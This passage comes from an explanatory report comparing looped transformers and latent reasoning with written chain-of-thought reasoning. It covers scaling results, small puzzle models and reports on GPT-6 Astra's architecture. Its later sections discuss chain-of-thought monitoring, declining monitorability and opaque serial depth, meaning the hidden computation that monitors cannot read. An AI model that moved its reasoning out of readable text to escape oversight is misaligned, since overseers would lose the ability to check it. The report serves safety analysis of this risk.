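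*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports a larger gap on the 30-question 2026 AIME. Ouro 2.6B scored 26.7% (eight correct answers) and Qwen3-4B scored 3.3% (one). Ouro was trained with a new form of reward training designed for loops, and Qwen3 with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B scored zero, but a model of that size reached 35% on the 2025 exam in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the baselines' training or test settings probably explain much of the gap.

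### What one more loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the value of a loop more directly by training 116 small models from scratch with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops. The largest training budget was about 50 times the smallest. Every model applied 20 layers to each token. Ordinary models had 20 different layers, while looped models had two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block that was repeated to make up the other 16, for example four layers run four times. Models of the same width therefore needed almost the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the looped ones stored fewer parameters.

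The measure of quality was validation loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. They fitted this formula to all the runs:

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^−α + B × D^−β

N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scale would remove, and A, B, α and β describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The exponent φ measures how much looping adds. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the extra loops would add nothing if φ were 0. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

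For example, an ordinary model with 20 layers and 1 billion parameters has 50 million parameters per layer. The version with four loops stores only eight layers (400 million parameters) and a small component that re-injects the input, for about 410 million parameters in total. The four layers that run once count for 200 million. The four in the shared block also hold 200 million, but looping multiplies their effective parameter count by 4^0.46, or 1.89, to give 378 million. The effective total is 578 million, so the looped model should predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens. It still executes 20 layers per token, so it takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter model.

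The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Loops | Parameters stored | Predicts text like an ordinary model of | Costs as much to train as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 2 | 610 million | 750 million | 1 billion |
| 4 | 410 million | 580 million | 1 billion |
| 8 | 310 million | 460 million | 1 billion |

Training a model with four loops takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training an ordinary model to the same loss. In a larger test, with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the main experiment, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 nats (the unit of loss) higher than the ordinary model's, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 seen in the smaller runs.

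The exponent φ fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues sent corrections back through only the later loops, as Huginn's training does. It rose to 0.65 when they gave the model two parallel streams of information between loops, but they did not give the ordinary model a comparable upgrade.

This experiment measures how much quality models lose by reusing weights. It doesn't test the main benefit claimed for loops, because all the models compared are equally deep and the looped ones can do no more sequential steps per token than the ordinary ones. The looped models' lower quality is part of the latent method's shortfall (b in the earlier identity), since an unrestricted system could also use 20 different layers. The result therefore does not show that hidden computation is worse than reasoning in words.

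Other comparisons also find that loops save parameters more readily than training compute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained a looped model and an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters on the same data, with equal arithmetic per generated token. The looped model came within about a point of the ordinary one on math and reading comprehension, but the ordinary model did better on factual knowledge and common sense and took less compute to train. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tested models of 70 to 500 million parameters and found that each extra loop helped less than the one before, and that very many loops lowered quality.

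*UpLoop* (2026) offsets the extra training compute for repeated passes by starting with a shallow model, which takes less compute to train, and adding depth and loops later. At three sizes, the looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, training tokens and training compute, and they had higher average scores on other tasks. The finished model should still take more compute to run than an ordinary model of the same size, because it uses some of its parameters twice.

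*UpLoop* also tests the causal role of the second pass. When the researchers blocked that pass from reading the value that a math or coding problem depended on, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 75.0%, compared with 89.5% when they blocked an unrelated value. The second pass therefore helps the model solve these problems, at least by looking up information from the text.

### Stored facts and multi-step reasoning

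A model could become much better at reasoning and still have a higher validation loss, because the loss is averaged over all the words in ordinary text and few of them depend on a long calculation. Suppose one word in a hundred requires several steps of reasoning, and looping lowers the loss on those words by 1 nat. The average would fall by only 0.01, too little to offset an increase of 0.06 from storing fewer facts.

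*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped model can in principle simulate a written chain of thought. According to Schwethelm and colleagues' summary of its experiments, looped models did worse than ordinary ones trained with the same compute at predicting text and recalling facts, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. This pattern makes sense because facts take up parameters, while a rule such as how to carry a digit can be stored once and used repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. When they supplied a relevant fact with each question in one science test, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, close to OLMo-2-7B's 53.4%.

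Schwethelm and colleagues tested the idea on 18 tasks by fitting a separate exponent to each type.

| Measure | Exponent φ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.46 |
| Recalling facts | 0.58 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 |
| Math word problems | too noisy to estimate |
| Simple reasoning puzzles | too noisy to estimate |

The loss from sharing weights is smaller when the answer is in the passage than when the model has to remember it, which supports the split. But the models tested were too small to show a reliable difference in math or reasoning, even in the larger runs. The claim that loops favor reasoning at equal compute therefore depends mainly on experiments at a single compute budget. These tests also measure how well a model predicts the correct answer directly after the question, so they provide little evidence about models that can write out their steps.

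### Two loops in practice

Developers of larger models have settled on two loops. Gao and colleagues' Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2 billion. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of running the whole stack twice.

The paper compares Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, 3 billion of them active, trained on the same 800 billion tokens. Loopie trailed at first and took the lead after about 600 billion tokens. It also led in four pairs of smaller models. The training budgets, which the paper describes as matched, were matched in elapsed time. By the paper's own estimate, Loopie used about 1.42 times as much arithmetic. It could do this in the same time because it stores fewer intermediate results in memory, which lets each processor handle twice as many texts at once and work more efficiently.

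Elapsed time may well be the right measure for a company that rents processors by the hour, and on that measure Loopie is a counterexample to the view that loops waste training compute. It doesn't contradict the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, who held the amount of arithmetic fixed. Loopie's loops may make better use of the hardware.

After fine-tuning and reward training, Loopie scored 92.1% on the 2024 AIME and 83.8% on the 2025 AIME, about the same as Qwen3-30B-A3B (90.1% and 83.8%). It reached these scores by writing very long answers. During reward training, the researchers first capped answers at 32,000 tokens, then raised the cap to 64,000 once more than a tenth of the answers were reaching it.

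*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports even larger practical gains. The model has 3 billion non-embedding parameters, runs its whole stack of layers twice and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. Running the stack more than twice added little benefit and slowed training considerably. In the table, SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, HMMT is a math competition and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

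| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 12B | Nanbeige4.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.1% | 44.2% | 63.6% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 69.6% | 51.5% | 82.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 81.7% | 78.8% | 87.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 65.6% | 72.0% | 72.5% |

Two passes through 3 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 6 billion, so the model also does less computation per token than either rival. But its developers changed the training data and the fine-tuning along with the architecture. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 16 points higher than their previous 3-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, which they class as a test of knowledge, but only 7 points higher on GSM8K. Loops should help less with knowledge than with reasoning, so much of the improvement probably comes from better data.

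Nanbeige4.2-3B also generates long outputs. After its first fine-tuning, it averaged 25,905 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem and scored 65.5%. Two rounds of reward training based on the quality of its answers cut the average to 15,182 tokens and raised the score to 72.1%. The number of loops stayed at two throughout, so the shorter outputs came from the reward training.

Loopie and Nanbeige4.2-3B both reason in long written chains, so their gains raise the best score achieved with readable reasoning as well as the best score achieved by any system. A monitor loses relatively little visibility, because two passes through the layers add only modestly to the depth of computation that isn't written out.

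Loops also make a model harder to serve to many users. *LoopCoder-v2* notes that each loop adds to the delay before every token, and that the usual implementation stores a separate set of attention data for each loop. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) reports that the second pass roughly doubled the model's peak memory for attention. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that looping nearly all of a 1.1-billion-parameter model eight times cuts the number of conversations that fit on one large processor from 105 to 16. Huginn could share stored attention data between loops without scoring worse on a chat benchmark, but in Nanbeige's experiments sharing consistently reduced the benefit of looping.

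### A direct comparison with written steps

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, compared loops with text on a task where each loop replaces one written step. He split the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into 6 opening, 12 shared and 6 closing layers, and trained the model on problems such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve. Eve passes to Kai," where the question is who comes third after Ben. During training, he graded each loop on its own step, so the correct answer was Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the third.

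In this model, the loops carry out the reasoning steps. After another 1,000 training steps in which only final answers were graded, 97.7% of the intermediate states on problems of up to four steps were still correct. When Shapiro ran extra loops, the model moved on to the next person in the chain 93% of the time, which it would not do if it had memorized the answers.

The controls were the same base model trained to write out the steps and two models trained to answer directly. Training problems had up to eight steps and test problems had up to 14, with 128 problems at each length. The looped model had two versions, one with the whole shared block retrained and the other with only 6 million added parameters trained.

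| System | 1–10 steps | 11–14 steps | All | Time at 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, block retrained | 96.4% | 53.1% | 84.0% | 0.30 s |
| Looped, added parameters only | 98.0% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 0.49 s |
| Written steps | 99.9% | 2.5% | 72.1% | 2.28 s |
| Direct answer, 0.5 billion | 34.1% | 11.7% | 27.7% | 0.77 s |
| Direct answer, 1.5 billion | 46.7% | 11.3% | 36.6% | 0.90 s |

On problems of up to ten steps, the model that wrote out its reasoning was slightly more accurate than the looped model. The looped model's overall lead comes entirely from longer problems, where the writing model fell from 127 correct answers out of 128 at ten steps to 13 at eleven and none after that. Shapiro suggests that the text became too long for a small model to keep coherent. A simpler explanation is that the writing model ran out of tokens. It produced 96 at every problem length because of a fixed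 cap, and if ten steps take nearly all of them, an eleventh would not fit. A gradual loss of coherence would also be unlikely to cause such a sudden drop. Rerunning the test with a higher cap would help distinguish the two explanations.

The looped model also had advantages over the written model. Shapiro set the number of loops to the number of steps in each problem, and a component he trained to choose the number was right only 9% of the time. The looped model had been trained for longer too, although doubling the written model's training from 2,000 to 4,000 steps produced only one more correct answer.

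The speed advantage of looping, 7.6 times at 14 steps, depends mostly on how many tokens the written model uses for each step. One loop takes about 21 milliseconds and one written token takes about 24, so looping is about ten times faster per step if the written model needs nine or ten tokens. If it wrote only the names, "Max, Eve, Kai", at one or two tokens each, most of the advantage would disappear.

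Looping probably also used more arithmetic, because every loop reprocesses the whole prompt. With a 100-token prompt, 14 loops through half the layers take about as much arithmetic as running 750 tokens through the base model, while reading the prompt and writing 96 tokens takes about as much as running 196. The looped model is still faster because it can process all the prompt's positions at once.

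### Paying for depth on every token

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* points out that a written chain of thought is also a kind of loop, with one new token per pass. The two differ mainly in when they use extra compute. A looped model uses it during pretraining, on every one of trillions of tokens, including the many that need no extra thought. A model that writes out its reasoning needs no extra compute in pretraining and uses more only when a problem calls for more steps.

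Stopping the loops early on easy tokens can reduce the compute needed when the model is in use. Geiping and colleagues ended Huginn's loops once its prediction had stopped changing, which barely affected its score on a chat benchmark (5.56, against 5.63 without early stopping). This does not reduce the compute the developer used for pretraining.

Replacing a long chain of thought could also take far more loops than a model was trained with. At 32 loops, Huginn gets 132 layers of depth from each token, so a chain of 100 tokens gives it up to 13,200. Reaching the same depth within a single token would take about 3,300 loops, a hundred times the average it trained with. Many problems need far less depth than their written solutions provide, and a few dozen well-trained loops might be enough for those. But the best large looped models today use two to four loops and still write thousands of tokens,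 so nobody has yet shown that pretraining with loops can replace a long chain of thought, however much compute it uses.

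## Small puzzle-solving models compared with large language models

The looped language models in the last section still write out most of their reasoning. Some much smaller looped models write only their answers. Their developers report that these models beat language models thousands of times their size on puzzles, or solve the puzzles far more efficiently. If those comparisons were fair, they would be strong evidence that reasoning in words makes models less accurate or less efficient.

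### How the small models refine an answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Qwen3-1.7B. HRM reads a puzzle as a grid, with one token per cell, and fills in every cell of the answer at once. It then revises the whole grid in up to 16 rounds. In each round, a "low-level" module updates its hidden states twice and a "high-level" module updates its own once, and the sequence then repeats once. Each round amounts to 24 layers of computation, or 384 layers over 16 rounds.

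Training compares the grid with the correct answer after every round and adjusts the weights, so HRM, unlike Coconut, needs no written solutions.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters. A single two-layer network keeps a current answer and a separate set of working vectors. It updates the working vectors six times and then the answer once, and runs this sequence three times per round. Making the network deeper and repeating it less often lowered TRM's Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfit the small set of training puzzles.

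Both papers use the same tests. Sudoku-Extreme consists of puzzles on which a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. The task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze, and that route is always more than 110 steps long. In ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows two or three examples of a colored grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in two attempts or fewer. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

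| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Direct answer | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | not public | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
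| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The small models learned the Sudoku and maze tasks from 1,000 examples each, though Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku. HRM solved nearly all the Sudokus only after Wang and colleagues trained it on 3.8 million.

The "direct answer" row shows an ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same puzzles, that answers without any rounds of revision. It scored 5 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning in vectors cannot explain that lead, because the transformer has no intermediate steps in words or in vectors. The lead probably comes from training on this kind of puzzle. The same transformer solved no Sudoku or maze puzzles, so repeated refinement clearly helps a small network on those tasks.

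### What drives HRM's score

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, changed one part of HRM at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. HRM also used more computation than the replacement, which may explain part of the drop. The replacement still revised its answer over several rounds and carried hidden states from one round to the next, so this result concerns the two-module design and does not compare reasoning in vectors with reasoning in words.

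The rounds of revision mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the rounds in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but run for only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the full gain at about 20 points, from 19% to 39%, so roughly three-quarters of it remained when the model did no revising at test time. The training schedule also accounted for most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA.

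HRM also trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the answers that count toward its score. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after full training. ARC Prize concludes that training mostly stores a separate procedure for each test puzzle in the model's weights.

At test time, HRM receives only the new grid and the puzzle's label, without the examples, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training. TRM has the same limit. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero with a blank or random label. TRM also runs on up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote, which raised its accuracy by 10.75 points compared with giving a single answer.

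It is unclear how closely the hidden rounds resemble step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate states into grids and saw what looked like backtracking on Sudoku and exploring several paths at once in mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM has several stable states for a puzzle, some of them wrong solutions, and tends to settle in the first one it reaches. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that decoding a state shows what information it holds but not how the model uses it.

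### BDH-CQ and the price of a puzzle

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, from the company Pathway, that avoids HRM's dependence on labels. The model has 150 million parameters. It reads a puzzle's example pairs one after another and updates an internal memory while its weights stay fixed. It then refines a set of hidden states several times before producing the answer grid. It was trained on large collections of similar puzzles, but not on the evaluation puzzles or their examples.

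BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles in two attempts, or 29.5%. In a version trained with varying amounts of latent computation, accuracy rose from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high effort, so the latent computation appears to help. BDH-CQ sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one of 24 test grids right.

The paper's main claim is that its small model costs less per puzzle than a large language model. The small model takes about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on one Nvidia H200 processor, which costs $0.00070 at $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, scored 34.2% at its low-effort setting and cost $0.040 per puzzle, 57 times as much. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to about 11.

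| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles | Cost per puzzle | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | public | $0.00070 | processor time to run the model |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | hidden | $0.040, later about $0.008 | OpenAI's price to customers |
| HRM | 32% | hidden | $1.48 | processor time to train and run the model |

The costs in each row cover different things. OpenAI's price covers idle hardware, staff and any profit, while BDH-CQ's figure covers only the processor time it used and leaves out training. HRM's figure includes training, because HRM has to train on a puzzle's examples before solving it. This makes the smallest model in the table by far the most expensive per puzzle. HRM costs 37 times as much as Luna did before the price cut and scores slightly lower. TRM costs even more than HRM, at $1.76. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive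 Models* (2025), TRM's training took four high-end processors more than 48 hours, well over the limit for ARC Prize's 2025 competition.

The scores are not strictly comparable either, because ARC Prize tests commercial models on a hidden set of puzzles. HRM's score fell from 41% on the public set to 32% on the hidden one. ARC Prize has not matched the two sets for difficulty, so BDH-CQ's score on the hidden puzzles could differ by several points.

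BDH-CQ's own cost is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, which also solved 118 puzzles. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be only about three times cheaper than Luna. A lighter setting solved 111 puzzles at $0.00088 per puzzle.

Language models can also attempt ARC-AGI-1 cheaply. Poetiq, a company that builds systems around existing language models, scored over 40% on it for less than a cent per puzzle with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

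### Current scores of language models

The best language models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compiles benchmark results, lists GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% as of November 10. Two people who attempted the test's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 was higher than most language models' scores in 2025, but it is less than a tenth of Opus 5's.

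As with ProsQA, scores this high limit how much accuracy a model could be losing by reasoning in language. If Opus 5 reasons in readable text, it loses at most 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 by doing so at its size and budget. This limit does not apply to a system that has to solve each puzzle for a tenth of a cent, which could lose much more.

AI companies now tune their models for ARC-style puzzles, which may also help explain the high scores and makes them weaker evidence of general reasoning ability. The limit on how much a model can lose by reasoning in language still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

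### Other differences between the systems

The small models' strongest results against language models are on Sudoku and mazes, where DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high solved nothing. But Wang and colleagues tested those language models through the companies' public interfaces without further training, while HRM was trained on the same kind of puzzle. Without a language model fine-tuned on the same examples, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from training. The shortfall of the language baseline, term (a) in the earlier identity, could account for all of it.

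The small models are also less general. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle. The best design for Sudoku replaces attention with a layer fitted to the 9-by-9 grid. It scored 12.7 points higher than ordinary TRM on Sudoku but solved no mazes. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same weights for Sudoku, law and translation, and most of its 671 billion parameters store knowledge that isn't needed to solve Sudoku.

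The format of the puzzles favors the small models too. HRM and TRM receive each cell in a fixed place and can change any cell in any round. A language model reads the grid as a line of text and writes its answer one token at a time. For a 30-by-30 maze, it has to keep track of 900 cells in a format that hides which cells are above and below each other. A single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect.

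A language model that can run programs can get around this by writing and running a short search program for Sudoku or mazes. Code counts as readable language under the definition used here. The zero scores therefore show only that these models could not solve the puzzles in the way Wang and colleagues tested them, and readable reasoning may be able to score close to 100%.

### A comparison that would isolate the medium

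A fair test would use one network, such as TRM, and change only what passes from one round to the next. One version would carry its hidden states forward, as TRM does now. The other would write its progress into the grid after each round, in symbols a person can read, and start the next round from those symbols alone. For Sudoku, the symbols could be pencil marks showing which digits are still possible in each cell. With nine yes-or-no marks in each of 81 cells, the grid can hold up to 729 bits.

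Both versions would fill in all the cells at once, so any difference in accuracy would come from replacing vectors with readable symbols. A third version would write the same symbols one token at a time. Comparing it with the version that writes them all at once would show how much accuracy is lost by writing in sequence, which is a separate handicap of language models.

All three versions would need the same training puzzles, the same number of altered copies and votes, and equal tuning effort. The pencil-mark version would also need a way to learn which marks to write, perhaps from the steps of a solver program. The researchers would compare accuracy when the versions use the same amount of arithmetic and when they run for the same amount of time, and would measure training compute the same way for each.

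When Jolicoeur-Martineau had TRM carry forward one set of vectors instead of keeping its answer and working vectors separate, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Working notes evidently help the model, but the notes were vectors in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether readable notes would work as well.

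## Evidence from deployed models: GPT-6 Astra

Outside researchers can run a controlled comparison on a small Sudoku network, but only the companies that build frontier models can run one on those models. They publish few of the results, but their products reflect what they learned. Until September 2026, public frontier models did their extended reasoning in text. If reasoning in text lowered performance much, one of these competing companies would presumably have abandoned it. By this argument, any loss in performance must be small.

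### Why companies might keep reasoning in text

In practice, a company chooses between two systems it knows how to make, but the argument assumes it could build the best possible latent system today. By the earlier identity, the latent system leads by (U − L) + a − b, and the company will switch only if that lead is worth the expense and risk. Suppose the best possible latent system would score 10 points higher than the best possible written one, but current written reasoning is 1 point short of its best and current latent methods are 12 points short of theirs. The latent system would then score 1 point lower than the written one, so no company would adopt it.

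Training is one reason the latent shortfall may be large. Long chains of continuous thoughts are slow to train, and gains in small models may disappear later in training. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026) describes a model that receives its previous hidden state together with the word it just produced. A 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter solutions to MATH500 problems without losing accuracy, but the solutions were no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

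The blog Astral Codex Ten emphasizes that models rely on human text. Models learn to work through problems partly from people's written reasoning, and there is no comparable supply of hidden states to learn from. The experiments with fine-tuned models fit this explanation, since the latent methods that worked on word problems mostly learned from written solutions.

Serving hardware explains less. Running many loops can sharply reduce the number of conversations that fit on one processor, which is a reason to avoid doing so. But a continuous thought takes about as much computation and memory as a word, so hardware is not an obvious reason to avoid them.

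Companies may also keep reasoning readable on purpose. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI hid its first public reasoning model's reasoning from users, starting with o1-preview, mainly to avoid later pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable. A company with this policy might reject a somewhat better model that reasoned in vectors.

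Restraint is a less convincing explanation for the whole industry, because every competitor would have had to show it, including the many developers of open models. More likely, none of them had a latent method good enough to justify switching. Their choices are fair evidence that the methods available by mid-2026 offered no large and easy gain. They are much weaker evidence about the true cost, U − L, because a useful method can take years to reach a frontier model. Researchers described looped transformers in 2018, but the first report of one in a frontier model came eight years later.

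### The reports about Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had built the model with recurrent depth, also called looping. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

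Pachocki replied the next day that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's main model from 2023. In it, he did not deny the use of loops. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred to Pachocki's statement.

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but does not give a number of layers or loops, and none of the revisions listed through September 29 concerns the architecture. In November, Sheffield and colleagues were still relying on press reports and Pachocki's statement. Astra could therefore still have more ordinary layers and no loops.

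The factor of two is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the statement with invented figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. A model could reach a depth of 180 by running 60 layers three times or by having 180 different layers. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, since those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. For example, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be three times as deep as a predecessor with two-thirds of GPT-4's depth.

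Astra still writes a chain of thought. OpenAI's system card says the company's reasoning models can produce a long one before answering. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, suggested otherwise, writing that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. That is wrong for looped language models such as Ouro and Loopie, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

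Kahn also reported that looped models can match standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Comparisons at matched compute have found much smaller benefits, or none. *SMELT* (September 2026), one of the more favorable comparisons, estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute. If Astra uses loops, they may have contributed only modestly to its performance.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture. One, according to *An Alien Mind*, is that better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and say greater depth could be a significant part of it.

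### Whether loops are just more layers

Much of the dispute is about whether looping differs in any important way from making a model deeper. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that repeats its two middle layers, so that a token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This model can do eight layers of work before it has to write a word, as can an ordinary eight-layer model. Developers have added layers for years without much objection. On this view, the total depth between words is what matters for monitoring. The looped model may even be slightly less worrying, because its repeated layers share weights and so can't learn as many different operations.

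The main reply is that loops make it easier to add depth later. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, and adding more makes all of pretraining slower and more expensive. The number of loops can be changed after training. Huginn, for example, trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. A company could train a model with many loops, release it with few, and increase the number when a competitor pulled ahead. OpenAI has not said how many loops, if any, Astra used in training.

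The benefit of extra loops usually levels off near the average number used in training. Changing a model from three loops to 300 would probably require much more training, and nobody has shown that it would work at frontier scale.

A change to how a looped model stores its attention data could have a larger effect. Normally, a token's first loop can use only what earlier tokens had computed by their first loop. If all the loops share one store to save memory, a token's first loop can also use the results of earlier tokens' last loops. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token without being turned into words. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the hidden depth of such a model grows in proportion to the length of its text. Geiping and colleagues proposed this sharing for Huginn, but there is no public evidence that Astra uses it.

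Several experts Kahn cites worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. People on both sides of this exchange had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues on preserving readable reasoning (TNW, 2026).

Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If that limit lowered Astra's performance, that would be direct evidence that keeping reasoning legible can make a model less capable. But a developer might choose few loops anyway, as the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B did. Astral Codex Ten notes that, with a fixed amount of computation, more work on each token leaves room for fewer tokens. A model limited to 1,000 passes through its layers can generate 1,000 tokens with one loop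 each or 250 tokens with four. OpenAI's limit may therefore not have lowered Astra's performance.

### Benchmark gains without a comparison model

According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

These gains do not show how much looping helps, because OpenAI has published no version of Astra trained in the same way on the same data but without loops. The launch page credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The safety overview mentions changes to the mix of pretraining data and to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning.

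Even a perfect comparison between Astra and an unlooped version of it would not measure the cost of reasoning in language. Both versions would write out their reasoning, so any gain from loops would raise L as well as U, as it did with Loopie. To measure the difference between U and L, OpenAI would also have to build a version that could replace its written reasoning with vectors.

The scores do limit how large that difference can be. If Astra counts as reasoning in readable text, then at its size and budget, having to reason that way can lower its score by at most 2 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 1 point on ARC-AGI-3. The limit is weaker if much of the important reasoning no longer appears in the text. It also applies only to accuracy, so a latent model might still reach the same scores with far less time or money.

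### Measuring hidden depth

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 would be more informative if it used a published measure and a known reference model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculation a model can do without passing through something people can read. They count the simple operations in that chain, each combining at most two numbers, and restart the count at every readable word.

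Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

where width is the number of values in a hidden state and each logarithm is rounded up. For an invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. The other rows change one feature at a time.

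| Invented model | Approximate hidden depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 8,600 |
| Hidden states twice as wide | 9,000 |
| Text 1,024 times as long | 9,600 |
| All layers run twice | 17,200 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 8.6 million |

Ordinary growth in width and text length changes the total far less than looping or continuous thoughts do. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a total above 17,000. A developer can calculate the total before training, because it depends on the model's design and how the developer plans to train and run it.

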